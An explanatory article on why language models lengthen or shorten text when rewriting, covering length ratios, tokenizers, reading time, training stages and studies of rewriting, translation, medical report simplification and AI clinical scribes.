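# Why AI rewriting often makes text longer

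## What counts as expanding a text?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use models such as ChatGPT and Claude to rewrite text, for example to turn notes into emails, reports into plain-language guides, or English into French. A common complaint is that the results are longer than the originals but contain no more information.

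In *LLM Inflation* (2025), the computer scientist Laurie Tratt illustrated the complaint with an office scene. Bob needs a new computer and has to write a four-paragraph business case to get one. He asks a model for four paragraphs explaining why he should replace his old, slow machine, and copies the result into an email. His manager realises from the first line that the email will take careful reading, so he asks a model to summarise it in one sentence. From the summary, the manager learns that the sender's computer is old and slow and makes him unproductive, and he approves the request, although nobody has read the four paragraphs. Bob's instruction had 21 words, and the summary had 18.

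People made this complaint before Tratt named it. *AI Written, AI Read*, by the cartoonist Tom Fishburne (2023), quotes the journalist John Herrman, who asked whether people looked forward to colleagues turning every "Sounds good" into a three-paragraph letter. Programmers make a similar complaint about code. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted the engineer Bryan Cantrill, who wrote that models left unchecked "will make systems larger, not better".

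In Tratt's example, the model did what Bob asked. His workplace wanted four paragraphs, and he passed that requirement on, so the example shows less about models than it first seems to. Tratt likewise blames people who reward long, obscure prose, and explicitly not the tools. The example doesn't show how long the text would have been if Bob had not specified a length.

### The length ratio

Reformulation means producing a new version of a given text in another wording, format, language or register, without a request for new content. Bob's case sits at the edge of this definition, since a business case calls for reasons that he never supplied. Turning a finished note into an email sits well inside it. The simplest measure of what happened to the text is the length ratio:

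length ratio = length of the output ÷ length of the source

Above 1 the text has expanded, and below 1 it has shrunk. Take an invented example. Daniel types a note of 25 words:

> Can't make Thursday's budget review: supplier visit clashes. Could we do Friday at 10 instead? I've attached the draft. Section 3 still needs Priya's figures.

He asks a model to turn it into an email to his colleague Marta, and the model writes 140 words:

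> Dear Marta,
>
> I hope you are having a good week so far. I am writing about the budget review that we have planned for Thursday. Unfortunately, I will not be able to attend, because a supplier visit falls at the same time. Would you be available to meet on Friday morning at 10 instead?
>
> I have attached the draft budget so that you can look through it beforehand. Please note that section 3 is not yet complete, as it still needs figures from Priya, so the overall total may change. She expects to send them by Wednesday evening.
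>
> I apologise for the short notice and for any inconvenience that this change may cause. Please let me know whether the new time suits you, or suggest another that works better. I look forward to hearing from you soon.
>
> Kind regards,
> Daniel

The length ratio is 140 ÷ 25 = 5.6. Marta is busy and asks her own model for a summary, which comes to 22 words:

> Daniel can't attend Thursday's budget review and proposes Friday at 10. His draft lacks Priya's figures for section 3, due Wednesday evening.

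That is a ratio of 22 ÷ 140, or about 0.16. From Daniel's original to the text Marta reads, the ratio is 22 ÷ 25 = 0.88, so she reads slightly less than he typed. But her version omits the supplier visit and adds a Wednesday deadline that Daniel never mentioned.

A rewrite can add words that restate the source, explain something the reader needs, or make a new claim. In Daniel's email, 72 words restate what he had said in 25. Six words ("so the overall total may change") state a consequence that the note only implied, which matters if Marta was about to pass the total on to someone else. Translation scholars call this explicitation. The eight-word sentence about Wednesday evening makes a new claim that nothing in the note supports. The other 54 words greet, apologise, invite a reply and sign off. They add nothing about the meeting, so they come closest to restatement, though people in some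 offices would find the email rude without them. Added words are padding if they give the intended reader nothing that they need and could not already infer. Whether any of these words are padding therefore depends on who Marta is and what she knows.

Some additions are hard to classify. In Tratt's scene, the manager's one-sentence summary mentions that the old computer makes Bob unproductive, which was not in Bob's instruction. This could be an explanation of why slowness matters, or a claim about Bob's work that nobody checked.

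A word count can't distinguish these cases. If the model had replaced the invented deadline with eight more words of apology, or with an eight-word warning that Marta badly needed, the ratio would still be 5.6. Measurements on real documents also show that length can be a poor guide to faithfulness. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote web pages in various ways to make AI search engines cite them more, and had a model score the results for faithfulness to the original source. Adding quotations gave a length ratio of 1.21 and a faithfulness score of 5.08. A different rewriting instruction gave a length ratio of 1.78 and a score of 7.90. Cutting the pages to about half their length gave a score of 7.99, only slightly higher.

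Several of those instructions asked for new material, so they go beyond reformulation. Sourirajan and colleagues point out that the scores measure distance from the source and cannot distinguish an invented statement from a true and checkable addition. To tell them apart, someone has to compare the two texts claim by claim and look up whatever the source does not support.

### Words, characters, tokens and reading time

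The unit used to measure length can also change whether a text counts as expanded, though within one language the differences between units are usually modest. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite written arguments, found that the rewrites used longer words, so a rewrite that cuts a tenth of the words will cut somewhat less than a tenth of the characters.

Different measures of length can give different results when comparing texts across languages. In *Universality in eye movements and reading* (2024), Liversedge, Olkoniemi and colleagues tracked the eyes of about a hundred students in each of three countries as they read the same short expository texts in their own language. The researchers had translated the texts from English and then back again to keep the content as close as possible. The table gives the lengths and average reading times, with the ratio to English in brackets.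 The character totals are approximate, calculated from the number of words and the average word length.

| Measure | English | Finnish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1,762 | 1,301 (0.74) | 1,774 (1.01) |
| Characters | about 9,990 | about 11,060 (1.11) | about 2,750 (0.28) |
| Reading time per sentence | 3,398 ms | 3,222 ms (0.95) | 2,989 ms (0.88) |

The Finnish translation had a quarter fewer words than the English text but a tenth more characters, with the same content, because Finnish uses word endings for much of what English expresses with articles and prepositions. Reading times differed much less than either count, but they depend on the readers as well as the texts. Liversedge and colleagues had found no such advantage for Chinese in an earlier, smaller study, and they suspect that Chinese students' reading habits have changed since.

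Models process text as tokens, each often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. Companies charge for model use by the token, but token counts are an unreliable way to compare the lengths of texts because they vary with the language and the tokenizer. With OpenAI's o200k tokenizer, English averages 1.22 tokens per word, while text in the West African script N'Ko averages 10.87, according to *The African Language Tax* (2026). In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted the same news sentences in several languages. The French version had 1.18 times as many characters as the English but 1.31 to 1.58 times as many tokens, depending on the tokenizer. For Chinese, the token ratio ranged from 0.95 to 1.40, so the same translation counts as slightly shorter than the English with DeepSeek's tokenizer and much longer with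 Mistral's.

A text's token count can rise even when no word changes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with a new tokenizer and warned that the same text could take up to about 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, tested one long text and counted 7,335 tokens, compared with 5,039 for the previous model, a ratio of 1.46.

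Reading time is closest to what a recipient cares about, and it does not simply follow the word count. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, analysed six collections of English reading data with more than 2.2 million measurements. Readers spent longer on words that were harder to predict, and the extra time grew roughly in line with a quantity known as surprisal:

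surprisal of a word = −log(probability of the word, given what came before)

Because of the logarithm, making a word ten times less likely adds about the same reading time whether its probability falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 20 or from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Word length and word frequency matter too, and *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) groups them with predictability as the "big three" word properties behind reading times. Marta could probably read "I look forward to hearing from you soon" faster per word than the sentence about section 3. The email would then take her less than 5.6 times as long to read as the note, but still longer than the note, because even stock phrases take some time to read.

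### How a model gets its habits

A model will write an email without being told how long to make it. The usual length of its emails comes largely from its training, which happens in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and writes by repeatedly picking likely ones. At this stage, the model can continue a letter in the style of a letter, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

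In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect instructions paired with the outputs they want, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes, and train the model to imitate those outputs. If the example emails are long, the model learns to write long emails.

Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people are predicted to prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual order. After the fine-tuning on instructions, developers train a reward model, a second model that learns from comparisons between answers to give any answer a score. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the notation of *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025), slightly simplified, training tries to make this quantity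 as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is the instruction, y the answer and r the reward model's score. The second part, the KL penalty, measures how far the model in training, π, has moved from the model it started from, π_ref, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty keeps training stable, but it also keeps the finished model's behavior close to the starting model's, including the typical length of its answers.

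This formula has no term for length, but length can affect r if the reward model has a length bias, meaning it scores longer text higher when the content is no better. Developers can counter this bias with a length penalty, a term that lowers the score as the output gets longer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, combines a ready-made reward model with a length penalty.

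Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a reward model. The program checks the answer by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running the code, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the check as a function that returns a whole number from 0 to some maximum. A correct solution gets the same mark whether it is fifty words long or five thousand, unless someone adds a length penalty.

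According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), RLVR has become the preferred way to train models to reason. It fits rewriting less well, because there is no single correct email to check Daniel's against. Developers have started to extend the method to such tasks by having another model mark the output against a list of criteria, called a rubric, so the score depends on judgement again.

### Is expansion the general rule?

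Any of these stages could make rewrites longer or shorter, so the complaint has to be tested on actual rewrites. Results so far are mixed. In *CLEAR*, Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 shortened the arguments in most collections, with average length ratios between about 0.63 and 0.95, but lengthened those in one collection, with an average ratio of about 1.40.

Cocktail, a benchmark for search engines, pairs passages by human writers with model-written versions, which are generally shorter. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examines whether search programs favour machine text because a model wrote it or because it is shorter. To separate these explanations, the study had to ask a model specifically for slightly longer paraphrases.

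Translation, by contrast, tends to make text longer. *HOMURA* (2026) reports a round-trip ratio, which compares a text's length before and after it is translated into another language and back. This avoids comparing word counts across languages. The ratio was above 1 for every model and language tested, and more than 60% of the text segments came back longer.

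## Do models lengthen text when they rewrite it?

When the language and the kind of document stay the same, models lengthen some texts and shorten others, depending largely on the original length. The most detailed measurements come from models from 2023 and 2024. Two studies of newer models focus mainly on style and meaning, and their data on length are less complete.

### Short arguments grew and essays shrank

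For *CLEAR*, Thomas Huber and Christina Niklaus of the University of St. Gallen asked models to improve written arguments. They began with six freely downloadable models and dropped two small ones, whose output was very short and barely legible. The remaining four, all from 2024, were OLMo, two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3, and Nvidia's adaptation of Llama 3.1, which was the largest.

The texts came from three collections. One has 89 arguments of about four sentences each, in English and German versions. Another has 402 student essays of about 17 sentences each. The third has essays on self-driving cars by 86 university students, each in three successive drafts. The researchers tried five ways of prompting. In the one they analysed most closely, they gave the model an argument and its topic, showed it three examples of human revisions, and told it to reply with only an improved version of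 the argument. They did not ask for a longer or shorter text.

The table gives the average lengths for Llama 3.1 with this prompt, in characters.

| Collection | Source | Rewrite | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short arguments | 472 | 662 | 1.40 |
| Student essays | 1,920 | 1,830 | 0.95 |
| Self-driving cars, first draft | 3,128 | 2,348 | 0.75 |
| Self-driving cars, second draft | 3,464 | 2,512 | 0.73 |
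| Self-driving cars, third draft | 4,075 | 2,551 | 0.63 |

The ratio falls as the source gets longer. The three drafts make the best comparison, because the writers and the topic stay the same. The students added about 950 characters on average between the first draft and the third, but the model's version of the third draft was only about 200 characters longer than its version of the first.

The results would differ somewhat if length were measured in words rather than characters, because the average word became 18 to 26% longer. The very short arguments, which grew 40% in characters, gained perhaps a fifth to a quarter in words. The student essays lost roughly a fifth of their words, though their character count barely changed.

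Llama 3.1 rarely added or removed whole sentences. In the self-driving-car drafts, it merged sentences five to eight times per essay and deleted fewer than one sentence per essay. Even though it merged sentences, the average sentence ended up with 13 to 17% fewer words, so the model must have cut material as it merged. In the very short arguments, it added a new sentence about once every twenty texts. Nearly all the growth happened inside existing sentences, which became about 30% longer. Huber and Niklaus suspect that the model was supplying details because the arguments were so brief.

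The researchers conclude that the models cut fluff from the longer texts. In a blind comparison, the two reviewers preferred the improved version 79% of the time, though they agreed with each other on only about two thirds of the texts, and both had co-written the study. Another result fits this conclusion less well. A program that sorted sentences by their role in the argument found about nine fewer premises, meaning reasons offered for a claim, in the average third draft, but only about three fewer sentences with no role in the argument. Merging two premises into one sentence counts as losing one, so many of the reasons may have survived in condensed form. The researchers read ten texts from each collection closely and saw no large chunks missing.

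Llama 3.1 often added a heading to each paragraph, and where a student had cited references, it added made-up ones. A rewrite can therefore be shorter than the original and still contain new claims.

The other models also shortened the longer texts on average. Across all four models, the mean length fell from about 2,116 characters to 1,779, a ratio of 0.84.

### Fifty rewrites in a row

A small tendency in one rewrite may become obvious after many. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) borrowed a method from research on how stories change as people retell them. The researchers gave a model a human-written text, gave the result to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction, and continued for 50 rewrites.

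The researchers started from 20 texts: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. For each text, they ran five chains per model and task. The tasks were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write something new inspired by it, and to continue it. Only the first counts as rewriting. The six models, all from 2023 and 2024, included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mistral's Mixtral.

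In one chain, GPT-3.5 rephrased an angry comment 50 times, shortening it from about 150 words to 48. In the original, the writer tells someone that they are "no friend of mine" and quotes two of that person's insults about his service in Vietnam. The final version omits the quotations and says "I need to end our friendship", which implies a friendship that the original denied.

Judging from plots of text length, Perez and colleagues reported that texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3, and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Their statistical comparison found no credible difference between the models in the length at which texts settled, but it was a poor test. They assumed in advance that differences would be about one or two units, and the resulting ranges were almost exactly as wide as that assumption. If the unit was a character, the test could not have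 detected a difference of several hundred characters.

The researchers also compared two models, Mixtral and the larger Llama 3, with their base versions, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions settled at shorter lengths. This is some evidence against the idea that instruction training causes long rewrites, but base models do not reliably follow a request to rephrase. They may finish the rewrite and keep generating text, in which case instruction training mostly taught the models when to stop.

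### Where repeated rewriting settles

If rewrites drift towards the same length whatever the length of the first text, that length is called a length attractor. To find it, Perez and colleagues plotted the length of each text after 50 rewrites against its original length, and fitted a straight line:

final length = I + s × initial length

Here I is the line's starting value and s is its slope. A text is at the resting point if it comes out as long as it went in. Writing L for that length gives L = I + s × L, and therefore:

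resting length = I ÷ (1 − s)

In an invented example where I is 150 words and s is 0.4, the resting length is 150 ÷ 0.6 = 250 words. A 50-word note grows to 150 + 0.4 × 50 = 170 words, and a 600-word essay shrinks to 150 + 0.4 × 600 = 390 words.

Both texts end at 40% of their original distance from 250 words. The note goes from 200 words below to 80 below, and the essay from 350 above to 140 above. Another 50 rewrites would bring them to 218 and 306 words. The distance keeps shrinking as long as s lies between −1 and 1.

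The researchers call 1 − s, here 0.6, the strength of the attractor. A strength of 1 would mean that every text ends at the same length after one chain, and 0 would mean that differences in the original lengths persist in full.

The line describes the length after all 50 rewrites, so it doesn't show how much a single rewrite changes the length. If the pull in the invented case were equally strong at every step, one rewrite would close less than 2% of the gap. The 50-word note would grow to about 54 words, and its writer might not notice. In practice the pull may vary from step to step, and the very short arguments in *CLEAR* grew by 40% in one rewrite.

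For every model and task, the fitted line had a resting point. This is limited evidence of an attractor, because a model that halved every text would also have a resting point, at a length of zero. The evidence is convincing only if short texts grow and long texts shrink. As a check, Perez and colleagues fitted the line to only the first ten rewrites and compared its prediction with the texts after 50. Judging by eye, they found that the lengths had moved in the predicted direction.

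Length also drifted less than some other properties. The amount of rude or hostile language was pulled much more strongly, toward almost none. The researchers varied the instruction to the smaller Llama 3 from "very minor" changes to "radical" ones. More freedom strengthened the pull for other properties but not for length, perhaps because the instructions specified how far to change the content but not how much to write.

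### Rewrites by newer models

In March 2026, *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) gave 300 personal stories to three leading models of the time, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories averaged 244 words and included transcribed oral histories and Reddit posts. One prompt was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another was to improve it while preserving the author's voice, and the third was only to rewrite it.

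The study doesn't report total lengths, but its sentence counts allow a rough inference. With the first prompt, Claude used about nine more sentences per story than the original, and its sentences were longer on average, so its rewrites were almost certainly longer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini used four or five fewer sentences per story, which is a large drop if a 244-word story has about 15. Average sentence length rose only about 7% across the three models, so the GPT-5.4 and Gemini rewrites were probably shorter than the originals.

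Van Nuenen prints a few passages, chosen because they changed a lot. In one, a narrator describes a breakup in one 41-word sentence. GPT-5.4 turned it into three sentences totaling 48 words, and later changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying". Gemini, told only to rewrite, shortened the first two sentences of an actuary's spoken account of the job from 29 words to 22.

The largest expansion came from Claude when it was told to preserve the author's voice. A story about cheering up a stranger online ends with a 24-word sentence about how happy the narrator felt. Claude replaced it with 50 words, adding that the feeling was "Not proud, not accomplished", though the narrator had mentioned neither feeling. A reader could not tell that this detail came from the model.

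Although the models apparently differed in how they changed length, they changed style in the same direction. Their rewrites used longer and more varied words, more abstract nouns, and fewer contractions, first-person pronouns and connectives such as "because". Taking the word "improve" out of the prompt made almost no difference, increasing the average stylistic change by about 5%.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used the first drafts of the 86 essays on self-driving cars that CLEAR also used. They gave these drafts to three smaller commercial models (gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) with several different instructions. In one set of tests, the model also received comments an expert had written to help the student revise. The study is mainly about changes in meaning, but it prints some essays in full. The table gives word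 counts for one of them, which argues against self-driving cars.

| Version | Words | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Student's first draft | 400 | |
| Student's own revision | 424 | 1.06 |
| gpt-5-mini, told to revise the essay | 567 | 1.42 |
| gpt-5-mini, told to revise it for grammar | 486 | 1.22 |
| gpt-5-mini, told to rewrite it at a similar word count | 378 | 0.95 |

The grammar version did much more than correct grammar. It added the claim that current AI struggles to interpret weather, sudden obstacles and the behaviour of other drivers. It also ended by recommending further cautious testing of self-driving cars, whereas the student had recommended spending the time and energy on ordinary cars and on educating drivers.

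The expert's comments may explain this result, though it could also reflect a tendency in the model to change any text it is given. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so following them would probably have meant adding material. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far each edit moved the essay's meaning, using a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Grammar edits moved the essays' meaning about three times as far with the comments as without them.

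Without the comments, the models followed the prompt much more closely. On another version of this measure, gpt-5-mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.051, compared with 0.240 when it had to rewrite them at a similar word count. For Gemini, the figures were 0.039 and 0.347. The extra 86 words in the table are therefore poor evidence that a plain request to fix grammar makes a text longer.

In the printed example, the model kept to a similar word count as instructed but still replaced much of the wording. Abdulhai and colleagues compared how often each word appeared before and after editing, on a measure where 0 means no change. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. The models' rewrites at a similar word count averaged between 0.57 and 0.62, so a length ratio close to 1 doesn't show that a model left the text mostly intact.

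### Do models pull texts towards a typical length?

The results from CLEAR suggest that models lengthen texts below some typical length and shorten texts above it. Models could have learned this length from their training examples. If this pattern holds, people could be right to complain that models inflate their notes, even though researchers, who mostly tested essays, found that models shorten them.

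The attractor formula gives a rough estimate of the typical length. A line fitted to the five pairs of averages for Llama 3.1 has a resting point at about 1,250 characters, or around 200 words. A line fitted to the three self-driving-car drafts alone has one at about 2,200 characters. Neither figure is reliable with so few points, but the gap suggests that the resting length depends on the kind of document.

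The model was asked to improve the text, and a good human editor given that task might also lengthen a four-sentence argument, which may well need more support, and cut a 30-sentence one, which may repeat itself. But the students, who had expert feedback after the first draft, made their essays 11% longer in the second draft and another 18% longer in the third. The model shortened all three drafts, so its cuts were not simply what any competent reviser would have done.

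The typical length of the rewrites could also come partly from the examples in the prompt rather than from the model's own tendencies. Huber and Niklaus built each example from the first five sentences that a human writer had changed in an essay. A model that roughly matched the length of these examples would expand a four-sentence argument and compress a 30-sentence essay.

In the newer results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently lengthened the same stories that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shortened. A single typical length shared by all models can't explain this, but each model could still have its own. The opposite drifts of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini also suggest this.

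The rule would be wrong if a model changed all texts in the same proportion. For example, a model that made both a 50-word note and a 2,000-word report 20% longer would have no length at which it stopped expanding text. The rule would also be wrong if long texts grew while short ones shrank. An average ratio cannot reveal either pattern, so a study has to report how the ratio varies with source length.

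A cleaner test would start with a long and a short version of each text, both with the same content. Researchers would ask current models to rephrase each version without changing its meaning, and would give no examples. If the short versions grew and the long ones shrank, that would show that models move text toward a middle length. If the two lengths stayed in the same proportion, the pattern in CLEAR would need another explanation, such as differences in what the texts lacked or the examples in the prompt.

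## What happens to length when the language, reader or document type changes?

When a model rewrites an English essay in English, the original's length is a reasonable standard for judging the result's length, but it works poorly for many other conversions. Spanish takes more syllables than Chinese to express the same thing, a patient needs explanations that a radiologist doesn't, and a doctor's note is often based on a conversation rather than a written source. Researchers therefore compare the result with something else, such as a human translator's version, and whether a text counts as longer or shorter can depend on which comparison they choose.

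### Translating out and back

*HOMURA* comes from Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, where a dubbed line has to fit into the time the original speaker took. It uses 1,000 lines of speech from videos about games, films, travel and other subjects. The average line has about 12 Chinese characters and lasts two and a half seconds. *HOMURA* measures length in syllables, which follow speaking time closely. When nine speech synthesisers read the English translations aloud, the correlation between syllables and duration was between 0.89 and 0.98.

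GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 translated the lines into English, German and Spanish. To estimate how much longer a translation should be, the researchers used linguists' measurements of how much information a syllable carries in each language. The models exceeded that estimate in all three languages, but the estimate is an average for a whole language and may not suit casual speech. The round-trip ratio does without it, by comparing each Chinese line with its own back-translation:

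round-trip ratio = (translation ÷ source) × (back-translation ÷ translation) = back-translation ÷ source

The ratio compares the original text with its back-translation into the same language, so differences in length between languages cancel out. Suppose Spanish needs 1.5 syllables for every Chinese one. A tight Spanish translation of a 10-syllable Chinese line has 15 syllables and becomes 10 when translated back, so the ratio is 1. If the model pads the Spanish to 18 syllables and the padding remains when the line is translated back, the result has 12 syllables and the ratio is 1.2.

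The table gives the average ratios. The ranges run from the lowest of the four models to the highest.

| Language | Expected ratio, one way | Models' ratio, one way | Round-trip ratio | Lines that came back longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.33–1.47 | 59–66% |
| German | 1.19 | 1.59 | 1.35–1.54 | 59–72% |
| Spanish | 1.49 | 1.84 | 1.35–1.99 | 60–69% |

The averages overstate how much a typical line grew. The researchers report a median round-trip ratio above 1.10, well below most of the averages, so a minority of lines must have grown a great deal. Averaging ratios also favours growth. If one line doubles in length and another halves, their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the two changes are proportionally equal. The lines are also so short that one extra two-syllable word adds about 0.17 to the ratio.

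Translating back into Chinese also adds length. If English needs 1.03 syllables for each Chinese one, the return translation should have a ratio of about 0.97, but the models averaged between 1.05 and 1.07. A text translated only once would therefore expand less than one translated there and back.

Translating a text into another language and back doesn't cancel every difference between the two languages. Chinese speakers often leave out a subject that English grammar requires. If a model adds "we" in English and keeps it when translating back into Chinese, the Chinese gets longer, even though the English needed the word. The round-trip ratio therefore counts some explicitation (stating what the original left implied) as well as padding.

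At least some of the added length was avoidable. In one line, a speaker tells viewers who don't know the original novel that they can still enjoy the story. The Chinese line has 29 syllables. Claude's translation began "Friends who haven't read the original work" and used 36. A model the Bilibili team had trained to translate briefly began "Haven't read the book?" and used 24.

The same four models expanded text much less on WMT24pp, a general translation benchmark, with one-way ratios between 1.00 and 1.07. The translations were probably into English, since the test's length limits match those for English. If so, the models came close to the expected ratio of 1.03. Bilibili's lines are unusual because they are very short, software cut them at pauses in speech, and viewers would normally have the picture to help them. HOMURA is therefore good evidence that models lengthen subtitles, but weak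 evidence that they lengthen translations in general.

### Comparing models with human translators

Comparing the length of model and human translations of the same text can also help separate the model's effect on length from the language's. Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2025) made this comparison in *Prompting LLMs*. They had eight open models translate English sentences from recorded talks into German, French and Spanish. The models were versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2, Mistral and Mixtral without instruction tuning. Each prompt included five sample translations, and the researchers repeated every test ten times with different samples.

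The human translators' German was 1.15 times as long as the English, measured in characters. With no instruction about length, seven of the eight models had ratios between 1.10 and 1.17, so their translations were about as long as the humans' or slightly shorter. Mixtral's ratio was 1.41. It had also lengthened texts in the repeated-rewriting experiment by Perez and colleagues, so it may be wordy in general.

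Javorský and colleagues wanted translations within 10% of the source length, as dubbing requires. Only 37.5% of the human German translations met that standard. Asking the models to meet it had little effect, even when the prompt included sample translations that did. Telling the larger Llama to match the source length exactly shortened its translations only from 1.15 to 1.13 times the source length. The ratio dropped to 0.91 only when the prompt asked for a shorter translation and the samples averaged about two thirds of the source length. The researchers suspect that models treat an ordinary translation as already matching its source in length, so they reproduce the proportions in their training data.

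In *Bridging Scientific Heritage*, Arabov (2026) found that three models fine-tuned to translate scientific and medical Arabic into Russian produced much shorter translations than the references. Their translations averaged between 5.9 and 6.9 tokens per item, compared with 9.0 for the references, giving ratios from 0.66 to 0.77. The items were short, and some were single terms such as "prostate disease".

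However, the references came from another model, Gemma 3, so the gap could mean that the fine-tuned models left things out or that Gemma was wordy. Arabov thinks the models favoured brevity over completeness. The study gives no lengths from before the fine-tuning, so it can't show that fine-tuning shortened the translations. The result is still surprising because one of the three models learned scientific translation entirely from Gemma's translations, yet its own were 2.3 tokens shorter on average.

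### Simplifying reports for patients

Medical reports rewritten for patients expanded the most. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* (Proff, Salam and colleagues, 2026) used 60 fictional reports that two radiologists had written in German, covering X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans. Three models from 2024 rewrote each report for readers without medical training.

| Version | Words | Length ratio | Sentences | Estimated reading time | Readability score |
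|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56 | | 12 | 15 s | 17 |
| Llama 3 | 244 | 4.4 | 17 | 64 s | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 269 | 4.8 | 23 | 71 s | 46 |
| Mixtral | 275 | 4.9 | 22 | 73 s | 44 |

The researchers calculated the reading times from the word counts by assuming that people read every version at about 230 words a minute, so the times provide no extra information. A patient could easily spend more than 15 seconds trying to understand an original full of unfamiliar terms.

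The readability score is the Flesch reading ease, on which higher numbers mean easier text. A common version for German is:

score = 180 − words per sentence − 58.5 × syllables per word

The formula has no term for the length of the whole text, so a report can grow almost fivefold and still score as easier. If this version applies here, shorter words account for the entire gain. GPT-4o's sentences averaged about 12 words, compared with fewer than 5 in the originals, which alone would have lowered the score by about 7 points. The score rose by 29 points anyway, so the average word must have gone from about 2.7 syllables to about 2.1. The new score is still in the range for college-level text, although GPT-4o was told to write at roughly an eighth-grade level.

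The prompt accounts for much of the growth. It required five parts, including the findings, a simple explanation and a concluding impression, so the model had to repeat much of the content. It also required the model to explain each medical term when it first appeared. Some of the remaining growth probably comes from grammar. The originals had fewer than five words per sentence, closer to notes than to prose, and turning notes into full sentences adds articles and verbs. This study therefore gives little indication of how much longer GPT-4o would make a report if simply asked to simplify it.

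A test closer to that case produced much less growth. In *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT*, Stephan, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to make 100 dental X-ray reports easier for a patient to understand. The average length rose from 201 words to 303, a ratio of 1.5. With a second prompt, for a version suitable for patients of all educational backgrounds, the average was 306 words. The researchers had told the model not to leave anything out, so it could add explanations but had little freedom to cut.

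The original reports also differed. GPT-4 had written the dental ones itself, in continuous prose, from dentists' checklists. They lacked the radiologists' clipped phrasing, so the model had fewer missing words to add. In both studies, people without medical training found the longer versions much easier to understand.

### Simplifying by cutting

Simplified text can also be shorter than its source. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes summaries for the general public alongside its technical reviews. A research competition asked teams to build systems that simplify sentences or abstracts from the technical reviews. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) describes an entry that generated five versions of each sentence and picked the best with a scoring formula. A quarter of the score depended on length. A version got full marks for length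 if its word count was 55% to 85% of the source's, a range Condrey chose by measuring Cochrane's own summaries.

When the system used Claude Sonnet 4, its output averaged 0.73 times the length of the source, and the entry ranked first among those that worked sentence by sentence. The prompt asked for roughly the same length, so the reduction probably came from its other rules and from the scoring. The prompt told the model to delete statistical details in brackets, such as confidence intervals, and to add no explanations. One example in the prompt replaced "dyspareunia (difficult or painful sexual intercourse)" with "pain during sex", which has half as many words and is easier to read.

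The same request to simplify therefore led to ratios of 4.8 and 0.73, mainly because the instructions treated difficult material differently. Proff and colleagues asked the model to explain it, while Condrey asked for it to be replaced or removed. Each choice suits its readers, since a patient has reason to care about every finding in their own scan, but someone who wants to know whether a treatment works can do without the confidence interval.

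### Turning consultations into clinical notes

An ambient scribe is a program that records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, usually with a language model. The length ratio would be far below 1 if the transcript counted as the source. Fifteen minutes of talk at 150 words a minute comes to 2,250 words, whereas the drafts in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* had a median of 168 words. Researchers instead compare notes written with an AI scribe to other notes, and the AI-scribe notes are longer in some studies and shorter in others.

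Most outpatient studies found longer notes. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review by Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues (2025), found six studies of scribes in everyday use, two of which reported length. Among 12 dermatologists, notes were 30 to 50 words longer than handwritten or typed ones, although the part the doctors wrote themselves shrank by nearly half. Among 19 primary-care clinicians who used the scribe in most visits, notes grew by 542 characters, or perhaps 90 words. Both groups are small, and the increases can't be converted to percentages without the original lengths. A later review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* by Wolfe and Welsh (2026), includes a study of 46 clinicians in several specialties whose notes became 20.6% longer.

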